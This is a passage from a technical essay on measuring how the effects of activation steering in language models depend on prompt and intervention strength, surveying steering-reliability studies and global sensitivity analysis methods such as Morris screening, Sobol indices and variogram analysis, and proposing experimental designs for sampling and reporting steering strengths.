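The prompt determines the starting activation and the activations in the rest of the network, so a steering vector's effect can depend on the prompt just as it can depend on a second vector. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured this in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 datasets, most of them about a particular behaviour or personality trait. Each prompt offered two answers, and the output measure m was the logit of the answer that showed the behaviour minus the logit of the other.

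They steered with seven multipliers λ from −1.5 to 1.5, in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of this line is the steerability score. The multipliers are symmetrical around zero and their squares sum to 7, so the slope is

steerability = (1/7) Σ λ m(λ)

A negative score means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect. Every behaviour had some prompts with negative scores, and in several datasets almost half of the prompts had them.

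Part of the variation came from features of the prompt that should not matter. In some datasets, the score depended heavily on whether the intended answer was labelled A or B, or whether it was "Yes" or "No". This happened even though Tan and colleagues had balanced these labels in the data used to make the vectors. The average score for a dataset was similar in the two models (rank correlation 0.77), which suggests that steerability depends more on the behaviour and the questions than on the model.

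An average over prompts can hide all this. If 60% of prompts have a slope of 2 and the rest have a slope of −1, the average curve is a straight line with a slope of 0.8. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* reports a real case in which the average effect of a gun-rights vector rose smoothly while a significant fraction of prompts moved the other way. The same post describes an SAE feature that seemed important for the name task as a whole but was active for only one of the two orders in which the names can appear. For 22 of the 26 heads in GPT-2's name circuit, the standard deviation of the restoration effect across prompts was larger than the average effect.

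Averaging over prompts can also make sudden changes in output look gradual. If each prompt's output jumps at a different intervention strength, the average rises gradually as the strength increases.

The share of prompts on which a push has the opposite of its average effect depends on the size of the push. In the toy function with a = 0, suppose prompts start at positions b₀ spread evenly between −1 and 1 along the second direction. A push of size s changes Y by s² + 2b₀s. The average change is s², which is positive at every size, but the change is negative on prompts where b₀ is below −s/2. A push of 0.1 therefore lowers Y on 47.5% of prompts, a push of 1 on 25%, and a push of 3 on none.

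The steerability score gives yet another result for these prompts, a slope of 2b₀, because the s² term cancels out as it does in Mohapatra and Bassett's influence formula. Half of the prompts therefore get a negative score, even though a push of 3 raises Y on all of them. A score fitted over a symmetrical range describes the difference between pushing forwards and backwards, which may not match the effect of a single forward push.

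### Predicting which vectors will be unreliable

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) examined the activations used to make steering vectors for signs that the vectors would be unreliable. The thesis covers 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 250 pairs of answers for each vector.

The first predictor is how closely the individual differences between paired activations agree with their average. Braun found that vectors were more reliable when this agreement was higher. For example, if half of the differences are (1, 1) and half are (1, −1), their average is (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine of only 0.71 with it. If every difference is (1, 0), the average is the same but the cosine is 1.

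The second predictor is how well the activations for the two kinds of answer separate along the steering direction. Steering was also more reliable when they separated better. Braun concludes that steering vectors are unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the size of the activation difference and how strongly steered text showed the trait. This seems to contradict the second finding, but separation depends on the spread within each group as well as the size of the difference. Two groups whose averages are 10 units apart overlap heavily if each has a standard deviation of 20, while groups 2 units apart are easy to distinguish if the standard deviation is 0.2. The two studies also measured success differently, one from the logits of fixed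 answers and the other from generated text. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) notes that estimates based on separation do not always match steering results, so good separation is a reason to test a vector, but the test is still necessary.

Braun suggests that steering may also be unreliable because different prompts may need very different steering strengths. The thesis uses a multiplier of 1 by default. If steering fails at that strength, we can't tell whether the direction is wrong for the prompt or only the strength is.

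## Global sensitivity analysis: measuring effects over a whole range

Engineers and environmental scientists use global sensitivity analysis to study computer models in which the effect of each input depends on its size and on the other inputs. An analyst varies all the inputs together over their whole ranges and works out how much of the variation in the output comes from each one. In a steering experiment, the inputs could be the sizes of pushes along several directions, and the output could be a logit difference.

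### Origins of the field

*An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) starts in 1905, when Karl Pearson proposed a measure of association for nonlinear relationships. Ronald Fisher formalised the design of experiments in the 1920s and 1930s. By the 1950s, researchers widely used factorial designs, which vary several factors together, as in the two-by-two test of the previous section. Faster computers in the 1980s let analysts run a model on large random samples of input combinations. Max Morris published a screening method that takes little computation in 1991, and Ilya Sobol' published a way of dividing up the output's variance in 1993. Specialists in global methods held their first international conference in 1995.

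Most analysts still use simpler methods than global sensitivity analysis. Tarantola and colleagues found global methods in only about a fifth of publications on sensitivity analysis. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 subject areas. Of these, 41% used global methods, 34% changed one input at a time, and the rest were unclear or contained no sensitivity analysis. The reviewers could identify the model as linear in fewer than one paper in ten.

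### The case against changing one input at a time

A local analysis takes the derivative of the output with respect to each input at a single baseline, as attribution patching does. A one-at-a-time analysis makes larger changes but returns each input to its baseline before changing the next. Activation patching works this way, using one prompt's activations as the baseline.

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, object to one-at-a-time designs on geometric grounds. Suppose that each of d inputs can vary between 0 and 1, so that all possible combinations fill a cube with sides of length 1. A design that starts at the centre and moves one input by up to half a unit never leaves the ball that just touches the cube's faces. The ball's share of the cube's volume is

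π^(d/2) / (2^d × Γ(d/2 + 1))

where Γ(d/2 + 1) is the factorial of d/2 when d is even. The share is about 52% for three inputs. For ten inputs it is π⁵/(1,024 × 120), or about 0.25%. Even that is generous, because the design visits only the lines through the centre and not the rest of the ball.

The calculation shows how much of the cube the design leaves untested, but not whether anything unexpected happens there. If the inputs' effects add up, measurements along the lines are enough to predict the output at every corner. Saltelli and colleagues accept one-at-a-time designs only for linear models. This is slightly too strict, because testing each input at several sizes would also be enough for a curved model without interactions. If the inputs do interact, predictions based on these measurements will be wrong, and the measurements won't reveal the error.

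Larger steps can still miss an input's effect. Saltelli and colleagues describe a common measure that takes the change in output between an input's lowest and highest values, with the other inputs held at the baseline, and divides it by the distance between those two values. For the toy function Y = a + b² + ab, with both inputs between −3 and 3 and a baseline of zero, this measure is 1 for a and 0 for b, the same as the local slopes at the baseline.

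### Morris's elementary effects

Morris (1991), in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, kept the simplicity of one-at-a-time changes but repeated them from many random starting points. From each starting point x, the analyst changes every input in turn by a fixed step Δ and records its elementary effect:

EEᵢ = [Y(x₁, …, xᵢ + Δ, …, x_d) − Y(x)] / Δ

With R starting points and d inputs, this takes R(d + 1) runs of the model. The analyst then summarises each input's R effects by three numbers:

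- the mean μ, which keeps the sign of the effect
- the mean absolute value μ*, a later addition that prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling
- the standard deviation σ, which is large if the effect changes from place to place

For the toy function with a step of 3, the elementary effect of a is 1 + b. The effect of b is a + 2b + 3, where b starts between −3 and 0 so that the step stays in range. For evenly spread starting points, the summaries are as follows.

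| Input | Mean μ | Mean absolute value μ* | Spread σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1.67 | 1.73 |
| b | 0 | 2 | 2.45 |

The mean for b is zero because the step raises Y from some starting points and lowers it from others. The mean absolute value shows that b typically has the larger effect. The spread, σ, is high for both inputs, but it does not distinguish interaction from curvature. All of the spread for a comes from its interaction with b, while half of the variance for b comes from the curvature of b².

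The result still depends on the size of the step. As the step shrinks towards zero, μ* for b rises from 2 to 3.25, while μ* for a stays at 1.67. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014) also point out in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* that the method cannot properly measure effects that occur over distances much shorter than the step. If the output rises and falls again within a short stretch, most steps miss the change.

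The method is mainly used to discard unimportant inputs before an analysis that requires more computation. Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, demonstrate it on a simple model of a river beside an industrial site. The eight inputs include the river's flow rate and the height of a protective dyke. They needed only five starting points, and therefore 45 runs, to show that three inputs had no influence on either the flood level or the cost of the dyke. For the flood level, σ was far below μ* for every input, which suggests a nearly linear model without interactions. For the cost, σ and μ* were similar in size for the most influential inputs.

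### Sobol indices

Sobol indices divide the output's variance among the inputs and their combinations. The analyst chooses a probability distribution for each input, such as a uniform distribution between −3 and 3, and draws the inputs independently. The function can then be written in only one way as a sum of a constant, a term for each input, a term for each pair, and so on, provided that every term except the constant averages to zero over each of its inputs. The variances of these terms add up to the output's variance.

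If a and b are uniform between −r and r, the toy function splits into

Y = r²/3 + a + (b² − r²/3) + ab

The constant r²/3 is the average of b². The remaining terms have variances of r²/3 for a, 4r⁴/45 for b and r⁴/9 for the interaction.

The first-order index of an input is the share of variance due to its own term:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | xᵢ] is the average output at a given value of xᵢ, taken over all values of the other inputs. Saltelli and colleagues interpret Sᵢ as the expected fraction by which the variance would fall if the analyst could fix xᵢ. They note that Pearson proposed this measure in 1905.

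The total index adds every interaction that involves the input:

S_Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

An input's total index is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst fixed all the other inputs. An input with a total index near zero hardly affects the output anywhere in the range.

| Range of both inputs | a alone | b alone | Interaction | Total index of a | Total index of b |
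|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 87% | 6% | 7% | 94% | 13% |
| −1.94 to 1.94 | 31% | 31% | 38% | 69% | 69% |
| −3 to 3 | 16% | 37.5% | 47% | 62.5% | 84% |

On the narrow range, a accounts for nearly all the variance, and the inputs seem almost independent in their effects. On the wide range, b accounts for more of the variance than a, and the interaction accounts for more than either input alone. The two main effects are equal when r²/3 = 4r⁴/45, which gives r = √3.75, or about 1.94. Single pushes from zero had equal effects at size 1. The crossover is higher here because variance counts only how much b² differs from its average over the range.

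With many inputs, analysts rarely calculate every term, since d inputs have 2^d − 1 of them, or 1,023 for ten inputs. They usually estimate only the first-order and total indices, by the following procedure:

1. Draw two random tables, A and B, each with N rows and a column for every input.
2. For each input i, make a copy of A with column i taken from B.
3. Run the model on every row of every table, which takes N(d + 2) runs.
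4. Compare each row of A with the same row of the copy. The two runs differ only in xᵢ, so half their average squared difference, divided by Var(Y), estimates the total index.

The toy function shows why step 4 works. Replacing a with an independent value a′ changes Y by (a′ − a)(1 + b). On the wide range, half the average of (a′ − a)² is the variance of a, which is 3, and the average of (1 + b)² is 4. Their product, 12, is 62.5% of the total variance of 19.2, as in the table.

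Iooss and Lemaître report that estimating one input's index to within 10% can take 10,000 model runs, although using points spaced more evenly than random ones sometimes reduces this tenfold. For the river model, they used N = 100,000 and the five inputs that had passed screening, which required 700,000 runs. They repeated this 100 times to see how much the estimates varied.

A surrogate, meaning a fast statistical approximation of the model, can replace most of these runs. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) treats surrogate-based approaches as one of the three main families of global methods, alongside screening and variance-based ones. Iooss and Lemaître fitted a surrogate to only 100 runs of the river model and used it to compute the indices, with a largest relative error of 17%. A smooth surrogate might be much less accurate for a network with activation plateaus, because 100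 points in several dimensions could easily be too few to locate a plateau's boundary precisely.

The river example also shows that a fitted straight line can miss an effect. A linear regression attributed 0% of the variance in cost to the dyke's height, but the height's first-order Sobol index was 12.5% and its total index was 18%. The likely reason is that a higher dyke prevents expensive floods but costs more to build, so the total cost falls and then rises as the height increases.

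### Measures built from derivatives

Kucherenko and Iooss review a cheaper method that averages squared derivatives over the whole range:

νᵢ = E[(∂Y/∂xᵢ)²]

Squaring keeps positive and negative slopes from cancelling. This measure uses the same gradients as attribution patching but takes them at many points instead of one.

For an input that is uniform over a range of length L, the measure puts an upper limit on the total index:

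S_Tᵢ ≤ (L²/π²) × νᵢ / Var(Y)

The proof considers the part of Y that depends on xᵢ, adjusted so that its average over xᵢ is zero. Such a function can vary a lot only if it is steep somewhere. On a range of length L, its mean square is at most L²/π² times the mean square of its slope, and half a cosine wave reaches this limit. For a normally distributed input, the input's variance replaces L²/π².

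Derivative-based measures are attractive because they are fast to compute. Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, note that a backward pass gives the derivatives for all inputs with no more than six times the computation of one run, so N sampled points take the equivalent of about 6N runs, however many inputs there are. With 1,000 inputs and 500 points, that is 3,000 runs instead of the 501,000 needed for Sobol' indices. Iooss and Lemaître put the practical limit of quantitative methods at a few tens of inputs and saw derivative-based measures as a way to handle more.

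A small νᵢ guarantees a small total index, but the total index can also be small when νᵢ is large. For the toy function on the wide range, ν is 4 for a and 15 for b. The limit for a is 76%, not far above its total index of 62.5%. The limit for b is 285%, which is uninformative because a share cannot exceed 100%. The function b² is steep at both ends of the range but returns to its starting value, so its slopes are large compared with the variance they produce.

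Rankings can be wrong for the same reason. In the toy function, ν ranks b above a once r exceeds 0.87, while the total indices rank a higher until r reaches 1.94. Kucherenko and Song found larger discrepancies in a standard test function with six inputs. The input with the highest total index, 0.48, had only the fourth-highest limit, and the input with the second-highest index, 0.40, had the second-lowest limit. The least important input did have the lowest limit, which fits their advice to use the measure to find inputs that can safely be ignored.

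That advice can fail with activation plateaus. Suppose the output is flat except for a sudden rise in the middle that takes up 1% of the range. The true value of ν is large, but a gradient measured at a random point has only a 1% chance of falling on the rise, so 50 such gradients all miss it about 60% of the time. The estimated ν is then zero, and the input looks safe to ignore. Sobol estimates avoid this problem because about half of all random pairs of values lie on opposite sides of the rise.

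### Making the step size part of the result

Morris's method uses one step size, derivatives use an infinitely small one, and a total Sobol index mixes steps of every size that fits in the range. Saman Razavi and Hoshin Gupta proposed in 2016 to report the result for each step size separately. Their method, Variogram Analysis of Response Surfaces (VARS), borrows the variogram, which geologists use to describe how quickly a quantity such as ore content changes with distance. For a step of size s along input i, it is

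γᵢ(s) = ½ E[(Y(xᵢ + s) − Y(xᵢ))²]

where the average covers all starting points from which the step stays in range. For the toy function between −3 and 3, γ is 2s² for a and ½s²[(6 − s)²/3 + 3] for b.

| Step size s | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 18 | 27 |
| 5 | 50 | 41.7 |

Here b has the larger effect for small steps, and a has the larger effect for steps above about 4.3. The order is reversed for pushes that start at zero, where b² is flat. Across the whole range, most starting points are on steep parts of b², while a very long step, such as from −2.5 to 2.5, returns b² to its original value. A statement such as "small pushes favour a" is therefore incomplete without the starting point of the pushes.

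We can derive the earlier measures from the variogram. As the steps shrink, 2γ/s² approaches ν. Averaging γ over the distances between random pairs of values gives the numerator of the total Sobol index, because the estimation procedure above compares such pairs. Two inputs can therefore have equal total indices even if one has its effect mainly over short steps and the other over long ones.

The University of Saskatchewan's *Variogram Analysis of Response Surfaces (VARS)* presents this attention to scale as an advantage over the Sobol and Morris methods, and describes VARS as computationally efficient. Puy, Lo Piano and Saltelli (2020), in *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?*, reject the claims that VARS is more efficient and more intuitive. They argue that it has no clear definition of an important input, and that its speed advantage disappears when it is compared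 with the best estimator of total indices. The lack of a definition is a drawback for anyone who needs a single ranking, as the table shows. It matters less to a researcher who wants to know at which intervention sizes a direction has an effect, because they can read that from the curve.

### Uses in neural networks

Most applications to neural networks vary parts of the input rather than the activations. To explain the decisions of image classifiers, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, divide a picture into an 11 × 11 grid and fade each of the 121 regions towards a plain baseline by a random amount. The total Sobol index of a region measures its importance to the classifier's score. With N = 32, this takes 32 × 123 = 3,936 runs per picture.

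They changed many regions together because covering one eye in a photograph of a face may barely affect the score, while covering both may change it a lot. In a picture of a lynx, they found that the tips of the ears mattered only when an eye was also visible, so the tips had a high total index but a low first-order index.

To test the explanations, Fel and colleagues deleted pixels from the most to the least important and tracked how quickly the classifier's score fell. Lower values mean a faster fall and a better explanation. On one network, the Sobol method scored 0.121, compared with 0.123 for integrated gradients and 0.127 for RISE, another random-masking method, which used about twice as many runs. On the three other networks, it again beat RISE but did slightly worse than integrated gradients. With only 32 comparisons per region, the indices must be imprecise, but ranking regions requires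 less precision than measuring their shares.

In a test on film reviews, the size of the perturbation strongly affected how well the explanations scored. A word cannot be partly removed, so Fel and colleagues removed each word whose random mask value fell below 0.5, which deleted half the words on average. For the language model BERT, the resulting explanations scored 0.662 on the deletion test, where lower is better. Removing one word at a time gave a much better score of 0.531. Lowering the threshold to 0.05, with the same network and index, removed only about one word in twenty and improved the score to 0.527. The deletion test starts from the complete review, so it probably favours explanations based on small changes to that review.

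*COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to testing directions. It approximates each last-layer activation of a text classifier, including RoBERTa models, as a sum of a few concept directions with non-negative coefficients. It then multiplies the coefficients by random masks, rebuilds the activation and runs the rest of the classifier. Each concept's total Sobol index measures how much the classifier's output depends on that concept, including through interactions with other concepts.

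This is a global analysis of interventions on directions, but a limited one. Only the final classification step follows the last layer, which leaves little room for plateaus or self-repair. If the masks lie between 0 and 1, as in the image method, they can weaken concepts but not strengthen them beyond their natural level. The indices would then measure how much the classifier relies on a concept that is present, not what steering towards it would do.

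*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) again presents Sobol attribution as a method for large vision models. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) treats a network as a general function of its inputs and lets the analyst choose whether to explain the network's output or its error.

### Range, sign and correlation

The word-removal test and the toy function both show that an input's share of variance depends on the range tested. In the toy function, direction a explains 87% of the variance over one range and 16% over another. The ends of the range have a particularly strong influence because variance depends on squared differences. If the range for a steering vector includes strengths at which the text collapses, the collapse may account for most of the variance, and the vector with the highest index may simply be the one that breaks the model at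 the lowest strength.

Sobol indices also have no sign. Changing the toy function to Y = −a + b² + ab reverses the average effect of a but leaves every share the same. Fel and colleagues tried to restore the sign by checking whether completely covering a region raised or lowered the classifier's score. In a test of whether explanations pointed to the right object, the signed version raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.8% for one network but lowered it from 89.6% to 86.7% for another. A single full-size change cannot give a reliable sign if the direction of the effect depends on the size of the change.

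A graph of E[Y | xᵢ] against xᵢ is more informative than the indices alone. Iooss and Lemaître recommend using such graphs alongside the indices, and analysts can estimate them from runs they have already made. For a steering direction, the graph would be its effect curve averaged over the other inputs. In the toy function, it is a rising line for a and a U-shape for b. Averaging can hide opposite responses, so a flat graph with a high total index suggests that the direction's effect depends on the other inputs.

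Correlated inputs cause a different problem, which Iooss and Lemaître listed among the field's open problems. Suppose Y = a, where a and b are normally distributed inputs with a correlation of 0.9, and b has no influence on Y. Then b predicts 0.9² = 81% of the variance in Y, so its first-order index is 81%. Its total index is zero, because Y cannot vary once a is fixed. The total index is supposed to include the first-order index, so the usual interpretation no longer works.

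Shapley effects give shares that are non-negative and sum to 100%. They come from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payment among players. The analyst imagines learning the inputs one by one, credits each with the additional variance it explains, and averages these credits over every possible order. In the example, a explains 100% if it comes first and another 19% if it comes after b, for an average of 59.5%. The remaining 40.5% goes to b.

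*On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) restates a theorem by Art Owen that connects these effects to Sobol indices. When the inputs are independent, each input receives an equal share of every interaction it is involved in. On the wide range of the toy function, input a therefore receives 16% plus half of the 47% from the interaction, or about 39%, and input b receives about 61%.

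Shapley effects divide the output's variance into shares that add up to the total even when inputs are correlated, but they do not show which inputs a model uses. In the correlated example, b gets two fifths of the credit for an output that does not depend on it. An experimenter who sets the pushes directly can avoid this by choosing their sizes independently, which makes the ordinary Sobol indices valid again. However, the pushes then produce unusual combinations of activations. If two coordinates have a correlation of 0.9 on ordinary text, one is above its average while the other is below on only about 14% of inputs, but with independent draws from the same two ranges this happens half the time. The indices then partly describe the network's response to activations that rarely occur on ordinary text.

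## Choosing, sampling and reporting intervention sizes

Taimeskhanov and colleagues observe that researchers who steer language models mostly choose the strength by trial and error. A more systematic design, based on global sensitivity analysis, is to sample many strengths, vary several directions at once and report how the effects change over the range. Parts of this design are already established in steering research. The central part, applying Morris screening or Sobol indices to steering strengths, is still a proposal, since no published study appears to have done this in a language model.

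The closest precedents apply Sobol indices to interventions other than steering. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) multiplies the coefficients of concept directions in image classifiers by random numbers between 0 and 1. Unlike steering, this cannot strengthen or reverse a concept. Deleting concepts in order of total Sobol index lowered the classifier's score faster than deleting them in order of a gradient-based ranking, but this test removes whole concepts, so it favours a measure built from large changes. *FACE* (2025) uses the same indices for image models, and Jourdan and colleagues use them for text classifiers.

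### From the claim to the output measure

A researcher needs to settle on a claim before choosing intervention sizes, because the claim determines which sizes matter. Suppose a researcher has 20 candidate directions in an 8-billion-parameter model and wants to know which affect whether it agrees with a user's mistaken opinion. To claim that a direction can control this behavior, the researcher needs to test strengths up to the point where the model's output breaks down, but to claim that the model ordinarily uses the direction, they need to test strengths within the range that occurs on ordinary inputs.

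A convenient output measure is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" after the model is asked whether the user is right. It takes one forward pass and needs no judge. Generated answers are closer to the behaviour of interest, but a person or model has to score them, and the scoring errors can depend on intervention strength. In *Look Before You Steer*, an automatic classifier found only 57.5% of the answers that showed the target behaviour. It agreed with an independent judge 78% of the time overall, but only 50% at the highest strength, where much of the text had collapsed. Researchers should check a judge on strongly steered text as well as ordinary text.

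Studies should measure more than the target behaviour. According to *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), researchers usually look for side effects with a few hand-picked measures. The paper maps how steering towards each of 67 behaviours affects the others in three models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric, so steering towards one behaviour could strengthen a second even though steering towards the second weakened the first. A study of agreement would need at least a measure of coherence and a test of some unrelated ability.

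### Measuring the natural range

To find the natural range, the researcher runs the unsteered model on varied text and records the coordinate along each direction. Percentiles describe this range more reliably than a standard deviation. If a coordinate is 0 on 99% of tokens and 10 on the rest, its standard deviation is about 1, so adding one standard deviation to a coordinate of 0 produces a value that never occurs naturally.

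The range can also differ from token to token. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) compared a Llama model's activations with and without a prompt that asked for sycophancy, and found that the prompt changed them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. An intervention of the same size at every token can therefore be typical of the text as a whole but unusual at most tokens.

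Comparing sizes across methods requires a common unit. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared methods whose coefficients had different meanings, so it expressed each change as a fraction of the activation's length. This fraction doesn't account for how much activations naturally vary, so it is best to also report the size as a multiple of their natural spread, along with the raw coefficient so that others can repeat the experiment.

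An intervention can change the activation even when its coefficient is zero. Bhalla and colleagues edited SAE features and rebuilt the activation from them, so the SAE's reconstruction error changed the activation even when they edited no feature. Adding a feature's direction to the original activation avoids this error.

### Sampling in three bands

Suppose the coordinate along a direction has a standard deviation of 2, the activation has a norm of 100, and the model's text becomes incoherent when the push reaches 60 units either way. The table divides this range into three bands. Their limits are illustrative and apply to both positive and negative pushes.

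| Band | Natural spreads | Raw units | Fraction of activation length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Up to 0.1 | Up to 0.2 | Up to 0.002 |
| Within the natural range | 0.1 to 2.5 | 0.2 to 5 | 0.002 to 0.05 |
| Beyond the natural range | 2.5 to 30 | 5 to 60 | 0.05 to 0.6 |

A uniform sample between −60 and 60 would put only about 8% of the pushes at 5 units or less. If the researcher sampled pushes along five directions independently in this way, all five would be that small in about one setting out of 250,000. Sampling each band separately keeps strong pushes from dominating the sample.

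A push of up to 2.5 spreads can still take an activation out of its natural range if the activation starts near the edge. Setting the coordinate to a natural value avoids this, but the length of the push then varies from prompt to prompt.

Near zero, one backward pass per prompt gives the local slopes for all 20 directions, which leaves little need for sampling. If the response is linear in this range and the directions have equal ranges, each direction's first-order index is its squared slope divided by the sum of all the squared slopes. For example, if two directions have slopes of 3 and 1 and the rest have slopes of 0, their indices are 90% and 10%. A few actual interventions, large enough that rounding doesn't hide their effects, can check whether the response is linear.

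Some studies already test both positive and negative coefficients. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tests 20 coefficients from −5 to 5 on a direction scaled to 5% of the average activation length, so its largest interventions of either sign are a quarter of that length. *Look Before You Steer*, however, measures behaviour only at positive strengths and leaves negative ones to later work.

In the outer band, widely spaced strengths can skip over the useful range. Bhalla and colleagues give examples from Gemma-2-2B in which an edit of 0.6 times the activation's length produced a sensible sentence about yoga retreats, while an edit of 0.7 times produced little but the word "yoga". The two examples use different prompts, so they don't show exactly where the output breaks down, but they suggest that doubling the strength at each step may be too coarse.

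### Varying several directions together

Researchers who set the pushes can draw each size independently, which keeps the Sobol indices valid even when the coordinates are correlated on ordinary text. The indices then describe the pushes rather than the coordinates, because a push along one direction also changes the coordinate along any direction that is not perpendicular to it. This is acceptable in a study of steering, where the researcher controls the pushes.

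Choosing the size for each direction independently can also produce combinations of values that don't occur on ordinary text. Suppose two coordinates each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary text, with a correlation of 0.9. Setting one to 2 and the other to −2 keeps both within their usual ranges. But the difference between them ordinarily has a standard deviation of only 0.45, so a difference of 4 is almost nine standard deviations from its average.

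Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, stay closer to natural activations. They replace what one attention or feed-forward part writes at the last token with what it writes there on another prompt. They choose the other prompt from the ten most similar ones, judged by the output score and by how much each layer contributes to it. Their index has the same form as the estimate of a total Sobol index:

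index = average of (Y − Y_swapped)² / (2 × variance of Y)

Guo and colleagues prove a limit on how far this index can differ from a true Sobol index. The limit is larger when the components' activations depend more on one another and when the swaps differ more from random draws of natural activations. Since a true index cannot exceed 1, they treat an estimate above 1 as a warning that the swaps have produced unnatural activations. An estimate below 1 does not guarantee that the activations are natural, because an unnatural activation may change the output only slightly.

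On factual prompts in GPT-2 small, this index ranked the first feed-forward layer highest of 24 components, while three standard measures ranked it between 9th and 13th. Swapping the layer's output did more damage than setting it to zero. Guo and colleagues infer from this that the layer carries content the answer depends on. The size of the intervention may also contribute to the extra damage. Two perpendicular activations of equal length are 1.41 times as far from each other as from zero, so swapping an activation can change it more than setting it to zero. Reporting the size of both changes would help separate these explanations.

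Swaps suit claims about how a network naturally uses a direction, but they do not let the researcher choose a size. For steering, a practical compromise is to draw the sizes independently, report how many settings give combinations outside the natural distribution, and repeat the analysis over a narrower range to check whether the ranking stays the same.

Joint pushes are also longer than single ones. Pushing by 10 along each of 20 perpendicular directions moves the activation 10 × √20, or about 45 units. The text may therefore collapse even though every push is far below the limit for its direction alone. A pilot run with random joint settings can show how much to shrink all the ranges. Discarding the settings that make the text collapse is not a substitute, because the push sizes in the remaining settings would no longer be independent of one another.

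The researcher should run each setting on every prompt, so that they can compute indices for each prompt before summarising them. If they averaged the outputs first, opposite responses from different prompts could cancel and give a direction an index of zero.

### Screening and its cost

Screening leaves fewer directions for the more compute-intensive analysis. The table gives the number of settings for one band and the number of model runs with 100 prompts.

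| Analysis | Settings | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Morris screening, 20 directions, 20 trajectories | 20 × 21 = 420 | 42,000 |
| First-order and total indices, 5 directions | 512 × 7 = 3,584 | 358,400 |
| The same, plus the 10 pairwise interactions | 512 × 12 = 6,144 | 614,400 |
| First-order and total indices, 20 directions without screening | 512 × 22 = 11,264 | 1,126,400 |

A trajectory starts at a random point and then changes each direction once. The pairwise terms require copies of the second random table as well as the first, which raises the total from 7 tables to 12.

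An 8-billion-parameter model performs about 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, or 1.6 trillion for a 100-token prompt. A graphics processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second processes that prompt in 4 milliseconds. Screening 20 directions and then estimating the indices and pairwise terms for five of them, in both bands beyond the near-zero one, takes about 1.3 million runs, or an hour and a half.

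Generated answers cost much more, because the model must produce them token by token and a judge must score them. At a tenth of a cent per score, judging 1.3 million answers would cost $1,300. One solution is to estimate the interactions from logits and generate text at only a small sample of the settings. Studies that vary one feature at a time also require many answers. In most of its Gemma experiments, *Look Before You Steer* tests 100 features at eight strengths on 100 prompts, for a total of 80,000 generated answers for one layer.

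The ordinary Morris method needs a small change to work in the outer band. Suppose every long positive push raises the output by 2 and every long negative push lowers it by 2. A fixed step that stays on one side of zero would show no effect. Redrawing the size at random from the same band, sign included, would reveal the effect with the same number of runs.

Screening can miss important directions. Suppose one direction matters only when another push is in the top tenth of its range. The probability that all 20 starting points fall outside that tenth is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Screening with small pushes alone is riskier still. For one set of features in *Look Before You Steer*, the response at a strength of 1 had a rank correlation of only −0.34 with the strength needed for a fixed effect. Screening should therefore use push sizes in the band the claim is about. Carrying one or two rejected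 directions into the second stage gives some check on what the screening missed.

With 512 base samples, the indices can distinguish a major influence from a negligible one but may not correctly rank two similar ones. For the toy function Y = a + b² + ab, with both inputs between −3 and 3, the total index of a is 62.5%. An estimate from purely random samples has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, even if the researcher knows the total variance exactly. Jourdan and colleagues spread their sample points more evenly, which usually makes the estimates more precise.

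### Directions that never reach the threshold

For a single direction, a useful summary of the effect curve is the smallest strength that produces a chosen effect. *Look Before You Steer* defines it as

α* = the smallest α for which B(α) − B(0) ≥ T

where B is the share of answers that show the target behaviour and T is 10 percentage points. The tested strengths were 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20. A threshold of 5 therefore means that the effect first reached 10 points somewhere above 3 and no later than 5.

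Some features never reached the threshold, so their α* is known only to be above 20. Statisticians call such values censored. In Gemma-2-9B, this happened for 2 of 75 features at layer 20 and 46 of 100 at layer 36. The average thresholds exclude the censored features and are similar at the two layers, 4.25 and 4.83. If the censored features are counted as above 20, the median for layer 36 lies between the 50th and 51st values, near the top of the 54 measured thresholds.

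The share of censored features depends on the chosen effect, T. For one set of features in Gemma-2-2B, it rose from 3% when T was 5 points to 30% when T was 20. The threshold also depends only on the first crossing, so a behaviour that appears at a strength of 3 and vanishes at 5 gets the same threshold as one that appears at 3 and persists.

Medical researchers use survival curves when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The same kind of curve could show the share of directions that have reached the threshold by each strength, even if testing stopped at different strengths for different directions. The standard method assumes that the stopping point is unrelated to the threshold. That is doubtful if testing stopped because the text collapsed, so it is better to count those directions separately.

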